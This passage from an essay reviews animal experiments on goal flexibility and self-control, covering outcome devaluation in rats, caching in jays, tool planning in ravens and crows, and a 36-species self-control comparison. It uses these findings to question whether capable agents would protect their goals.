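An animal could also choose sensibly without thinking about the pellet. Suppose pressing the lever produces a pellet half the time, a pellet is worth 10 units to the rat, and exploring the cage is worth 2. Pressing is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, more than exploring. One rat calculates this value each time it chooses, while another stores the value of 5 it learned from past presses.

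Now illness reduces the worth of a pellet to zero. The rat that computes the value of pressing gets 0.5 × 0 = 0, so it explores instead. The rat that relies on its stored value still has a value of 5 for pressing, so it presses. If each unrewarded press lowers this value by a tenth, it falls below 2 after nine presses (5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.94), and the rat stops. But a similar rat whose pellets never went bad would also stop after nine presses, because the lever gives neither rat any food during the test. Experimenters therefore compare rats whose reward has lost its worth with rats whose reward has not.

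Real rats can behave either way. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed the lever less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets beforehand, but not if they had earned 500. With enough practice, pressing had become a habit that the sight of the lever could trigger whether or not the rat still wanted the pellets.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain the change as a way to save time. In their model, an animal works out an action's current value only if the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the reward it could have earned in that time. Suppose that early in training there is a 30% chance that pressing is worth nothing. If it is, checking would lead the rat to explore instead and gain 2 units, so the expected benefit of checking is 0.6 units. If checking takes two seconds and the rat normally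 earns 0.1 units a second, it gives up 0.2 units to check, so checking is worthwhile. After long training, the chance might be only 5%. The expected benefit is then 0.1 units, and the rat does better to press without checking.

The model also explains why rats stay sensitive to devaluation for longer when they have two equally good actions to choose from. A small error in either stored value could then lead to the wrong choice, so checking remains useful. Keramati and colleagues connect this with an old observation that rats in mazes often pause at a junction and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing. They do this less as they get to know the maze.

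Overtraining does not always produce habits, though. After at least 100 training sessions, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after eight days of training but not after two or sixteen. This pattern does not fit the usual account, in which rats start out goal-directed and later become habitual.

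Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people by overtraining them. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. Some people do keep working for a food after eating their fill of it, but Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of them still wanted it, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead of food and made one of the two outcomes cost the participants money. Most of the 107 students analysed then stopped working for that outcome, and three days of training produced no more habit than one. The students who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, an animal that keeps pressing for food may be acting from habit, or it may still want the food because the experimenter failed to devalue it.

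### Learning what a reward is worth

A rat that has been ill after drinking sugar water may have to taste it again before it works less to get it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then had an injection that made them ill. When the lever was returned, only rats that had tasted the sugar water again since the illness pressed less. Their need for this extra taste suggests that the sugar had not simply become a warning of illness. Dickinson and Balleine concluded that the illness creates a hidden link between the sugar and nausea, and that the rat learns the sugar's new value when it drinks some and feels disgusted, a process they call incentive learning.

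Incentive learning also occurs when an animal's needs change. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new food, then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than rats that had stayed full, unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making hungry rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry. Rats also have to learn what a drink is worth when they are thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats trained while hungry to work for sugar water worked harder for it when thirsty only if they had first drunk it while thirsty.

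The psychologist Robert Rescorla found exceptions. After a single pairing of a food with illness, his rats did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the need to taste the food again might depend on how closely the food followed the action. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a drink of sugar water. Half the rats became ill immediately afterwards, and half became ill six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately did less of the second action, which came just before the drink, than the other rats, but as much of the first. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

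Their explanation is that an animal's learned reactions to food cues govern the actions closest to food, and these reactions change as soon as the food loses its appeal. Earlier actions in the sequence depend on the value the animal has learned from experience to give the food. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge described an example of immediate change in their 2013 paper, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Their rats had learned to shrink from a metal lever whose appearance signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When the researchers made the rats short of salt for the first time, the rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt in that state.

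The rat doesn't need to form an opinion of its goal in either case. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, a new bodily need changes what the rat wants, and in incentive learning, tasting the food does. A rat does reason in a modest sense when it connects the lever with a drink it now dislikes, but this reasoning only applies the drink's new value to the lever and doesn't produce that value. If the woman who was sick after her steak were like Balleine's rats, she would buy and cook a steak on Friday as usual, even if she thought about it on the way to the butcher, and discover her disgust only at the first bite.

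The argument that capable agents protect their goals assumes that they can foresee the consequences of changing them. Balleine's rats could not even foresee that they would value a food more when hungry. They could not guard their wants against changes they did not foresee, so the ease with which incentive learning changed those wants is poor evidence about agents that can foresee such changes.

### Birds, insects and fish

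Animals other than rats also pass devaluation tests. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that mice with limited training pressed a lever less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it than after drinking another flavour. Some of the best evidence from other animals comes from birds.

Nicola Clayton and Dickinson tested western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later. Each jay had two trays, and in each tray it hid three peanuts on one side and three dog kibbles on the other. It then recovered the peanuts from one tray and the kibbles from the other. Clayton and Dickinson fed the jay powdered kibble until it lost interest in kibble, secretly emptied both trays and let it search them.

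A jay that wanted peanuts would be expected to go to the tray where its peanuts should still have been. If it was merely drawn to the tray it associated more strongly with peanuts, it would be expected to go to the other one, where it had encountered peanuts six times (three when hiding them and three when recovering them), compared with three in the first tray. For half the jays, the foods were reversed. The jays searched mainly where the food they wanted should have been, and on the correct side of the tray, so they took account of which food was left as well as which food they now preferred.

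Hens have passed a simpler version of this test. After hens had learned where to find two kinds of food, Forkman fed them one kind and released them among empty containers. Seven of eight went to the place where the other kind had been. If each hen had chosen at random, at least seven would have done so about 3.5% of the time. Hens also show incentive learning. In *Incentive value learning in domestic hens*, some hens ate a new food while hungry and others ate it while full. All of them were later tested hungry with the food's empty dish. Those that had eaten the food while hungry pecked at the dish a median of 63 times, compared with 37 for the others.

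Pigeons may be able to learn what outcome an action produces by watching other pigeons perform it. In *Imitative learning of stimulus-response and response-outcome associations in pigeons*, Saggerson, George and Honey let pigeons watch others peck or press a panel for food. When the researchers made one of the outcomes less valuable, the watchers became less inclined to copy the action that had produced it.

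Mizunami and his colleagues taught thirsty crickets that a particular smell came before a drop of water (Mizunami, 2021, *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*). After four pairings in one day, crickets later sought out the smell, but they showed no preference for it if they had first drunk all the water they wanted. After four pairings a day for three days, they went to the smell even when they had drunk their fill. Twelve pairings in a single day did not have the same effect, so the spacing of the training mattered as well as the amount.

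Fruit flies also respond less to a smell that predicts sugar or water once they have had enough of it. Mizunami reports that honeybees responded less to a smell that had come with sugar after the sugar was paired with bitter quinine. Lai, Despouy and colleagues (2020) found in *Degradation of an appetitive olfactory memory via devaluation of sugar reward* that this kind of change in honeybees depends on the chemical messenger serotonin.

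These insects had learned that a smell predicted a reward, not that anything they did produced it. Their behaviour therefore meets only half of the definition, because it depends on the reward's current value but not on knowledge of what an action causes. Testing for that knowledge would require a task in which an insect works for its reward. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* describes a promising task from 2026. Bumblebees that could not reach a flower rolled a ball underneath it and climbed up, without having been trained to roll the ball. The lead author, Akshaye Bhambore, said that their behaviour appeared goal-directed. The evidence would have been much stronger if the experimenters had first made the bees dislike what was in the flower and the bees had then left the ball alone.

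Experiments on zebrafish have given conflicting results. *Food or friends* reports that zebrafish responded more slowly when experimenters replaced their food reward with the sight of other fish, and concludes that zebrafish represent goals. In another experiment, zebrafish trained to swim down a channel for a good food reward did not slow down when the reward got worse. Neither experiment is a devaluation test, because in both the fish received the new reward for their work and could adjust to it directly.

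Crickets can do at least half of what devaluation tests require, so that part of the ability is not rare among animals with small brains. If the tests measured a step towards reflecting on goals, the ability should be rare in such animals, unless reflection is much more common than anyone supposes. The crickets' performance therefore counts against treating goal flexibility in general as a sign of high capability, although a cricket may achieve it in a much simpler way than a jay does.

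### Reversing which choice pays

Researchers often measure flexibility by switching which of two options earns food. For example, a pigeon learns to peck red rather than green for food. The experimenter then rewards green instead, and switches back once the bird has adjusted. In serial reversal learning, the experimenter repeats these switches many times and counts the errors after each one. An animal that makes fewer errors as the switches continue has learned something about the task beyond which colour currently earns food.

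An animal that has learned to stay with an option after a reward and leave it after a failure will make just one error each time the rewarded option changes. This simple rule can produce a very good score, and it only requires the animal to remember what happened on the last trial.

In *Phyletic Differences in Learning* (1965), the psychologist M. E. Bitterman argued that species differ in whether they show this kind of improvement. Rats and pigeons got better over successive reversals, but his fish did not. He and his colleagues later found improvement in goldfish under different training conditions, so the early failures may have been due more to the procedure than to a limit in the fish. In 2014, Caroline Strang and David Sherry found that bumblebees also make fewer errors as reversals between two colours continue.

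Species that can all improve at reversals still differ in how well they do them. In 2007, Alan Bond, Alan Kamil and Russell Balda compared three North American members of the crow family. Pinyon jays, which live in large flocks, made fewer errors after reversals of both colours and locations than Clark's nutcrackers or western scrub-jays. The researchers linked this to the demands of social life. But with only three related species, any other difference between pinyon jays and the other two could be responsible.

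In reversal learning, a pigeon changes how it gets grain, but it wants grain before and after every switch. Reversal learning is therefore not the ability to give up a goal, as it is sometimes described, and a species could top every ranking for it without ever changing what it wants.

### Rats that look back

People who regret something judge one of their own decisions, so regret in an animal would come closer to reflection than anything in the lever experiments. Adam Steiner and David Redish looked for it in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making on a neuroeconomic task* (2014). Four rats had an hour to collect food on a circular track with four feeding places, each with its own flavour. As a rat entered each place, the pitch of a tone signalled how long the wait for food would be, and the rat could stay or move on.

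Each rat would wait longer for some flavours than for others, so Steiner and Redish could work out the longest it would wait for each one. Suppose a rat will wait up to 20 seconds for cherry and up to 15 for banana. If it turns down an 8-second wait for cherry and then finds that banana will take 30 seconds, it has made a mistake by its own standards. If it turns down a 40-second wait for cherry and then gets the same banana offer, it has only had bad luck. Steiner and Redish also looked at cases where a rat took a good offer and then met a bad one.

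After a mistake, the rats more often paused and looked back towards the place they had left. They were also more willing to wait for the bad offer, and ate quickly when the food came. While they looked back, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum resembled the activity when they entered the previous place more than the activity when they ate there, as if the rats were representing the choice they hadn't made more than the food they had missed. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex seem to feel less regret, which makes the comparison with humans more plausible.

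Hunger alone can't explain the difference, because a rat also misses a meal when it skips a bad offer. But Steiner and Redish couldn't randomize when a rat made a mistake. A rat that runs past a cherry offer it would normally take may be distracted or may change its mind too late, and either could make it look back and accept the next offer, however long the wait. A more modest reading is that the rat still remembers the better option and is drawn towards it. Its brain could compare what it is getting with what another action would have brought, which is useful for learning, without the rat blaming itself.

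Even if the rats felt regret, they regretted missing a chance to get food they wanted. Human regret is often like this too. Someone who sells a house just before prices rise may regret it for years without asking whether money matters as much as they assumed. To regret having wanted the wrong thing, a rat would have to find fault with its own liking for cherry, and nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to.

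### Which kinds of goal change these experiments reach

Of the four kinds of goal change, reversal learning shows a change of means, like the shopper switching butchers. The rat's backward glance, on the most generous reading, also concerns a choice of means. Devaluation goes further, because the animal comes to want an outcome less, as the woman did after steak made her sick. But it doesn't show an animal overriding a present want, because a rat that doesn't press the lever no longer wants the pellets much.

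None of these results shows reflective goal revision either. A rat that has eaten its fill of pellets will work for them again when it is hungry, and a rat that became ill after eating a food can lose its aversion by eating that food several times without getting ill. Being hungry or tasting a good steak would not make the woman who gave up steak on principle start eating it again.

Adapting the lever experiment to look for a change like hers would be hard. The experimenter would have to leave the pellets, the rat's body and the lever as they were, and wait for the rat to stop pressing. But the rat might stop because it was bored. Since it cannot give its reasons, the experimenter would need another way to tell boredom from a judgement that pellets were not worth the trouble.

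## Experiments on acting against a present want

A woman who skips her steak on Friday to be hungry for Saturday's feast is acting against a present want, because she still wants the steak. Researchers have tested whether animals can do the same by offering them a choice between something good now and something better later, and by giving them chances to prepare for a need they don't yet feel.

### Pigeons that give up a choice in advance

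In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two options. After a delay, the first option led to the same choice between rewards, and the second led only to the larger reward, still with its four-second wait. When the delay was short, the pigeons picked the first option and then took the smaller reward, but when it was long, they picked the second, which left them only the larger reward.

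People do this too. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a student who goes to the library to start a term paper because friends and television would tempt her elsewhere. She knows what tempts her and plans around it. The pigeon seems to know its own weakness as well, but its behaviour also follows from the way animals discount delayed rewards. A common formula for this, called hyperbolic discounting, is

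*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the present value of a reward, *A* its amount, *D* the delay before it arrives and *k* a number that sets how steeply its value falls. Mazur (1994), in *Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice*, reported results that were generally consistent with a hyperbolic decline of this kind.

Suppose that *k* is 1 and each second of grain is worth 1 unit. Two units now are worth 2 / (1 + 0) = 2, while four units in four seconds are worth 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8, so the pigeon takes the small reward. If both rewards come ten seconds later, the small one is worth 2 / 11, or about 0.18, and the large one 4 / 15, or about 0.27, so the pigeon prefers the large one. With these numbers, the preference reverses once the added delay exceeds three seconds.

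A pigeon at the earlier choice can therefore pick the option it values more at that moment. It has learned from experience that one option ends in two seconds of grain and the other in four. It doesn't need to predict that it will be tempted, or even notice that the second option removes a later choice.

The reversal depends on the shape of the discount curve. Under exponential discounting, each second of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so ten extra seconds would shrink both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. In the hyperbolic example, the ten seconds divide the small reward's value by 11 and the large reward's by only 3.

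Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, argue that a brain with several discounting rates best explains such commitments. A hypothetical pigeon might act on the average of two valuations. Every second of delay, one halves a reward's value and the other cuts it by a tenth. Two units now are worth 2 on both. Four units in four seconds are worth 0.25 on the first and 2.62 on the second, for an average of 1.44, so the pigeon takes the small reward. With ten seconds added to both delays, the averages are about 0.35 for the small reward and 0.46 for the large one, so the pigeon prefers the large one. The steep valuation still favours the small reward and the shallow one still favours the large, but with the added delay the steep one contributes almost nothing to the average.

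In a later study, *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a path on which they could still take the small reward but would be punished if they did. They chose that path but occasionally took the small reward anyway, so whatever had led them to commit did not always control them when the grain was within reach.

The pigeons in all these experiments wanted grain throughout, and only the passage of time changed which amount they valued more. Even so, a pigeon that commits itself does something like what Bostrom and Omohundro expect of a highly capable agent, since it acts on its present preference to block a different one it would have later. If discounting alone can produce this in a pigeon, an agent's restricting its own future choices is poor evidence that it has reflected on them. Discounting would be a weaker explanation if a pigeon committed itself in an unfamiliar situation,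 before it had experienced where either path led. The student can commit herself in such a situation, because she can guess that a television will distract her in a flat she has never visited.

### Chimpanzees that play while they wait

In 2007, the psychologists Theodore Evans and Michael Beran gave chimpanzees a container into which sweets dropped one at a time. A chimpanzee could take the container at any time, but doing so stopped the flow of sweets. The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys and magazines to handle. According to Scientific American's *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore*, they collected about 17 sweets with toys and 11 without.

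Evans and Beran tested whether the toys had helped only by accident, because the chimpanzees enjoyed playing and forgot about the sweets. They compared this with a condition in which the chimpanzees could see the sweets but not reach them. *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success* reports that the chimpanzees played more when the sweets were within reach and they had to resist taking them. That difference would be hard to explain if they had been playing only for fun.

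Chimpanzees could still play more when sweets are within reach without knowing that looking at sweets makes waiting harder. A chimpanzee may become agitated when it is close to food it is trying not to take, and an agitated animal may pick up whatever is nearby. Chimpanzees that played also ended up with more sweets, so ordinary reward learning could have strengthened the habit of playing when sweets were within reach. The comparison with unreachable sweets does not rule out either explanation.

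A later experiment by Evans and colleagues, reported in *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*, gives some reason to take them seriously. Some chimpanzees could touch and play with a companion while their sweets built up. They rarely did, and they waited no longer than when a barrier separated them from the companion. One might expect an animal that understood the use of distraction to try playing. The chimpanzees may have feared that the companion would steal their sweets, but they occasionally wandered away from the sweets even when the companion could have taken them.

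In the dog study, dogs that lay down, kept their distance from the bowls or looked away were more likely to wait for better food. However, a dog that wasn't very interested in the food would also look away and find it easy to wait. The chimpanzee experiment is better evidence because Evans and Beran decided when the toys were available.

Self-distraction comes closer than anything else in these experiments to Frankfurt's second-order desires, because the chimpanzee seems to be weakening one of its own wants. But it may do so only because that want would keep it from getting more sweets. Similarly, a man trying to save money might avoid shop windows without objecting to his desire for what is in them. The chimpanzee prefers 17 sweets later to 11 now, and the toys help it act on that preference.

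How long an animal waits may also depend on its past experience of waiting. In BioEd Online's *Chimps practise self control*, the anthropologist Brian Hare says that low-ranking chimpanzees often have to wait their turn for the best fruit. *Why might animals remember?* notes that waiting tasks may be poor tests of whether a species thinks about the future, because in many other environments a larger future reward is too unreliable to be worth waiting for. The same caution applies to correlations within a species. For example, *Waiting for a better possibility* reports that Eurasian jays that wait longer tend to do better on other cognitive tests.

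### Preparing for a need that is not there yet

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can act for a need they don't have yet. It allows that other animals can work for something they currently want, even if it takes a while to arrive. A chimpanzee waiting for sweets, for example, wants them now and will still want them in a minute. A person who has just eaten a large lunch can still shop for dinner, but on this hypothesis, an animal that has just eaten could store food only because of an instinct or a habit.

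Testing the hypothesis requires an animal whose present and future wants differ. Jays are suitable because they cache, or hide, food for later, and because eating their fill of one food leaves them still wanting others. In 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton fed western scrub-jays one food until the birds lost interest in it, then let them cache that food and another. Before some of the birds recovered their caches, the experimenters fed them the second food, so that they now wanted the first. A bird acting on its present appetite should cache the second food. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) says that Correia and her colleagues reported that the birds favoured the food they would want later, although they had little desire for it when they cached it.

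Raby and colleagues tested the same species in the same year. Each of eight jays woke on alternate mornings in a compartment that always contained breakfast or one that never did. They had only powdered food during this time, so they could not practise caching. Then, one evening, they unexpectedly received whole nuts, which they could cache in either compartment. On average, they cached about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (*p* = 0.02), according to *Time in mind*.

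If the jays were anticipating hunger, they had a kind of foresight that Balleine's rats lacked. But they provided for their future appetite without resisting or judging it. On the most generous interpretation, a jay gives a want it will have tomorrow some weight against one it has today.

### How a jay could do this without foresight

Suddendorf and Corballis, two psychologists who doubt that animals imagine the future, objected that Correia's jays did not actually prefer to store the food that would become more desirable, according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*. If so, the experiment could show at most that the birds moved some of their effort towards that food.

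The birds also had three rounds of caching and recovery, so they could have learned from the first. Suppose a jay finds a pine nut when it is tired of everything except pine nuts. If it remembers putting the nut there, the pleasure of finding it could strengthen its tendency to cache pine nuts in that place. It would then cache more of them in the second round without thinking about the next recovery. Amodio and colleagues call this the mnemonic association hypothesis. It requires a good memory but no foresight during caching.

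This can't explain the breakfast experiment, because those jays cached only once. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested instead that jays may tend to hide a food in places where they have not usually found it. Spreading food out would protect it from thieves that raid a single spot. A jay with this tendency would put nuts in the compartment where it got no breakfast, even if it never thought about the morning.

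Independent evidence suggests that evolved drives account for much of scrub-jays' caching. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) found that jays with no choice about where to cache kept caching even when it was never rewarded. When they could choose between a place where their caches were always there at recovery and one where they were not, they quickly learned to use the better place. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* found that the jays were just as ready to cache food they would get back in 49 hours as food they would get back in one. An animal that weighed its future meals would be expected to care about the difference, unless it was confident of being equally hungry at both times.

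In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) asked whether learning could explain all of these results together. Clayton had helped run most of the original experiments. Their simulated jay has a separate hunger for each food, a memory of what it hid where and how long ago, and a set of caching weights, numbers that set how strongly it tends to put each food in each place. A weight rises when the bird recovers good food from that place and falls when it finds the food rotten or missing. Weights also rise slowly while the bird is hungry near a possible hiding place. This rule produces the breakfast result, because a bird that has spent several hungry mornings in one compartment will be more inclined to cache there in the evening.

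The model does not simulate future events, yet it reproduced most of the findings from 28 experiments about as well as a rival model that planned by replaying past events. When the simulated experiments used as many birds as the real ones, about half of the most important statistical tests came out as they had in the originals. With ten times as many birds, 85% to 90% did. These results call for caution because Brea and colleagues adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment. With the same settings throughout, the model could not capture how much the results varied between experiments. The experiments to date can therefore be explained without foresight, though they don't show that jays lack it.

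Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and Shettleworth's propensity would lead birds to cache in different places. Eurasian jays visited compartments A, B and C in rotation over nine days, and some of them found food on every odd-numbered day but never on even-numbered days. These birds found food twice in A (days 1 and 7), once in B (day 5) and twice in C (days 3 and 9). A bird that spreads its food out should therefore cache most in B, but a bird that plans for the next day should cache most in A, because it would be due to visit A on day 10 and would find no food there.

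The jays instead spread their caches about evenly. A statistical comparison gave even caching a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the propensity and 0.002 for planning. But the task may have been too hard. Only six birds completed this version, each was tested once, and the pattern they had to learn changed daily, whereas in Raby's experiment each compartment stayed the same. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the breakfast experiment also failed with a related species, the Canada jay, though Brea and colleagues point out that six birds may have been too few there as well.

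The results from other species do not correspond to general capability. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, squirrel monkeys have passed a test of acting for a future need, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed. Macaques provide the best evidence that any animal monitors its own memory. If their failure is genuine, a species can monitor its memory well without being good at providing for its future wants, which counts against treating the two abilities as parts of one growing capacity for reflection. However, the squirrel monkeys' success is open to some of the same objections as the jays', and a macaque might fail for reasons unrelated to foresight.

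### Ravens that save tools and tokens

Animals that specialize in caching food might have evolved rules that apply only to caching. Ravens also cache food, but they don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. For *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token for food. They then offered each bird a tray with the stone or token and three useless objects, while the box and the person who bartered were absent. The birds got a chance to use the stone or token 15 minutes later.

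Five ravens took part, most of them in both tasks. All of them chose the right object on their first trial of each task, and they later used it in six of these eight trials. With a 17-hour delay, they chose and used the tool in 89% of trials and the token in 96%.

Kabadayi and Osvath then added a small piece of food to the tray. When the tray held no tool or token, the ravens always took the food. When it did, they chose the tool over the food in about 74% of trials and the token in about 73%. If they could use the object straight away, they chose it every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that success on the first trials rules out habit, and that the effect of the delay shows that the ravens chose the objects for their future use. If the objects had become attractive in themselves, they should have been equally attractive whatever the delay.

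Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf were among those who thought the ravens' choices might have a simpler explanation. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) explain in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* that the right object was the only one on the tray that had ever led to food, so a raven might have valued it more in the present, whether or not the bird imagined using it. A study of children supports this worry. Children under five who had seen a problem were offered two objects that they associated with something good, only one of which would solve the problem. They chose at random, although they could remember the problem.

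Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed how an object could acquire such a value. In his model, each situation has a stored value *w*. When one situation leads to another, the model updates the first by

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*),

where *u*′ is the inborn value of what comes next, *w*′ is its stored value and *α* is the learning rate. A second equation of the same form updates the value of each action. Lind set *α* at 0.2, the large reward at 6 and the small one at 2.

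In Lind's model, when a raven first exchanges a token for the large reward, the value of standing before the experimenter with a token rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second exchange, some of that value passes back to the token itself, whose value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The ravens had 35 exchanges before the experiment began. By then, ignoring the small costs that Lind attaches to actions, the token is worth about 5.98, and a raven choosing between it and a small reward worth 2 will nearly always take the token. The raven has exercised self-control in the sense that it left food on the tray, but it did so without any conflict between a present want and a future one.

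The model also does better when there is no delay, because choosing the object then always leads to food immediately. A simpler model that does not pass value back to earlier situations fails completely and learns to take the small reward. So if Lind is right, the ravens did more than repeat rewarded movements, but they didn't need to picture a future event.

*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to Redshaw and colleagues, defines flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no evolved predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition. The model does not match the ravens' behavior perfectly. After a 15-minute delay, it hardly ever takes the small reward instead of a token, whereas the ravens did so in 15 of 56 trials. This difference is not evidence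 that the ravens were planning, because a bird that was planning should have taken the token too.

The raven experiment also does not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The ravens liked the large reward both when they chose the token and when they exchanged it. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reports the view that this is the hardest problem in testing animals' foresight, because an animal that already wants the reward can work towards it for that reason alone. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to let the ravens eat their fill of the reward before offering them the token.

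### Crows that choose among useful tools

Boeckle and colleagues, including Suddendorf and Clayton, agreed in advance on a fairer test and ran it with New Caledonian crows. The crows first learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to release it from a box and a hook to operate a dispenser. In each trial, a crow saw one of these devices with food in it, moved to another compartment, and five minutes later chose from all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes later, it could return to the device. Every tool had earned food before, so a crow could not solve the task just by picking the item with the highest value.

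The crows learned this sequence with the tube alone. They did best to take the stick when the tube held meat and the tray held apple, and to eat the meat at once when the foods were swapped. Of the nine crows that began training, four reached the test, in which they saw either the box or the dispenser. Guessing would have given them 2 correct trials out of 10. One crow got 9 right, two got 7 each and one got 3.

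In Lind's model, at least in the form he used for the ravens, a crow would favour the stick, which had earned the most food in the previous stage. The successful crows must have remembered which device they had seen. However, they had already learned which tool went with which device, so seeing the box might have made stones attractive for the next few minutes even if the crows didn't expect to see it again. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation but can't completely rule it out. They suggest letting the crows watch someone remove or destroy the device before the crows choose. A crow that still picked the stone would probably be responding to the memory of the box. If it took the apple instead, that would show that it had been choosing the stone for what it could get with it, and that it could give up a means that had become useless, though it would still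 want the meat as much as before.

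## Comparisons across species and the problem of shared ancestry

Most of the experiments described so far tested one species at a time. To find out whether more capable species monitor themselves better or resist temptation more reliably, researchers have to give many species the same test. They have rarely done so, and their largest comparison tested an ability that has little to do with reflecting on goals.

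### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on one or both of two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent tube, and an animal that reaches straight for the food hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in container A three times. The experimenter then puts food in A again but moves it to container B while the animal watches, and the animal has to search B instead of A.

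Absolute brain volume, unadjusted for body size, was the best predictor of how well a species did. It explained between 43% and 60% of the differences among species in their cylinder scores and in their averages over both tasks. Brain volume relative to body size explained only 3% of the differences in the averages. Results from the A-not-B task alone were less clear, because Asian elephants had the largest brains and the lowest score. When MacLean and colleagues excluded the elephants, absolute brain volume predicted performance on this task too.

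Primates that eat more kinds of food also did better. A model that combined diet with brain volume explained 80% of the differences in performance among primate species, and diet made a larger separate contribution than brain volume. Flexible animals may be better at exploiting new foods, or a varied diet may let a species feed a large brain.

In both tasks the animal wants the food throughout and only has to stop itself from making a useless movement. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that the results therefore provide little evidence about how self-control evolved. An animal that walks round to the end of a tube gives up nothing it wanted, unlike the chimpanzees that let sweets pile up.

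### Small brains that do as well

Only seven of the 36 species were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to three more bird species, all from the crow family. The ravens made no errors in ten trials each, matching the chimpanzees' score, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's.

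| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on the cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Western scrub-jay | 2.9 | 76.7% |

Someone who thinks capability brings self-restraint could accept all this and conclude that brain volume is a bad measure of capability. Crows rival apes in many other tests, so their cylinder scores may be what their capability would predict. Domestic cats are harder to explain this way. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that cats could also match apes and crows, but did better with large cylinders than with smaller ones. If the size of the cylinder can change a species' score that much, part of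 the difference between any two species may come from how well the cylinder suits them.

Among the ten bird species with cylinder scores, Kabadayi and colleagues found that performance increased with both absolute and relative brain size. But five of the ten belong to the crow family, and two of the others are sparrows, so the trend may be largely due to a single difference between crows and smaller songbirds.

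### Opting out and looking for information

Data on metacognition cover far fewer species. Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, pooled eleven papers in which pigeons, rats, large-billed crows or honeybees could decline tests. On average, the animals declined about 30 percentage points more of the hardest tests than of the easiest (95% confidence interval 15 to 44). Their accuracy was 6 points higher (3 to 9) on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

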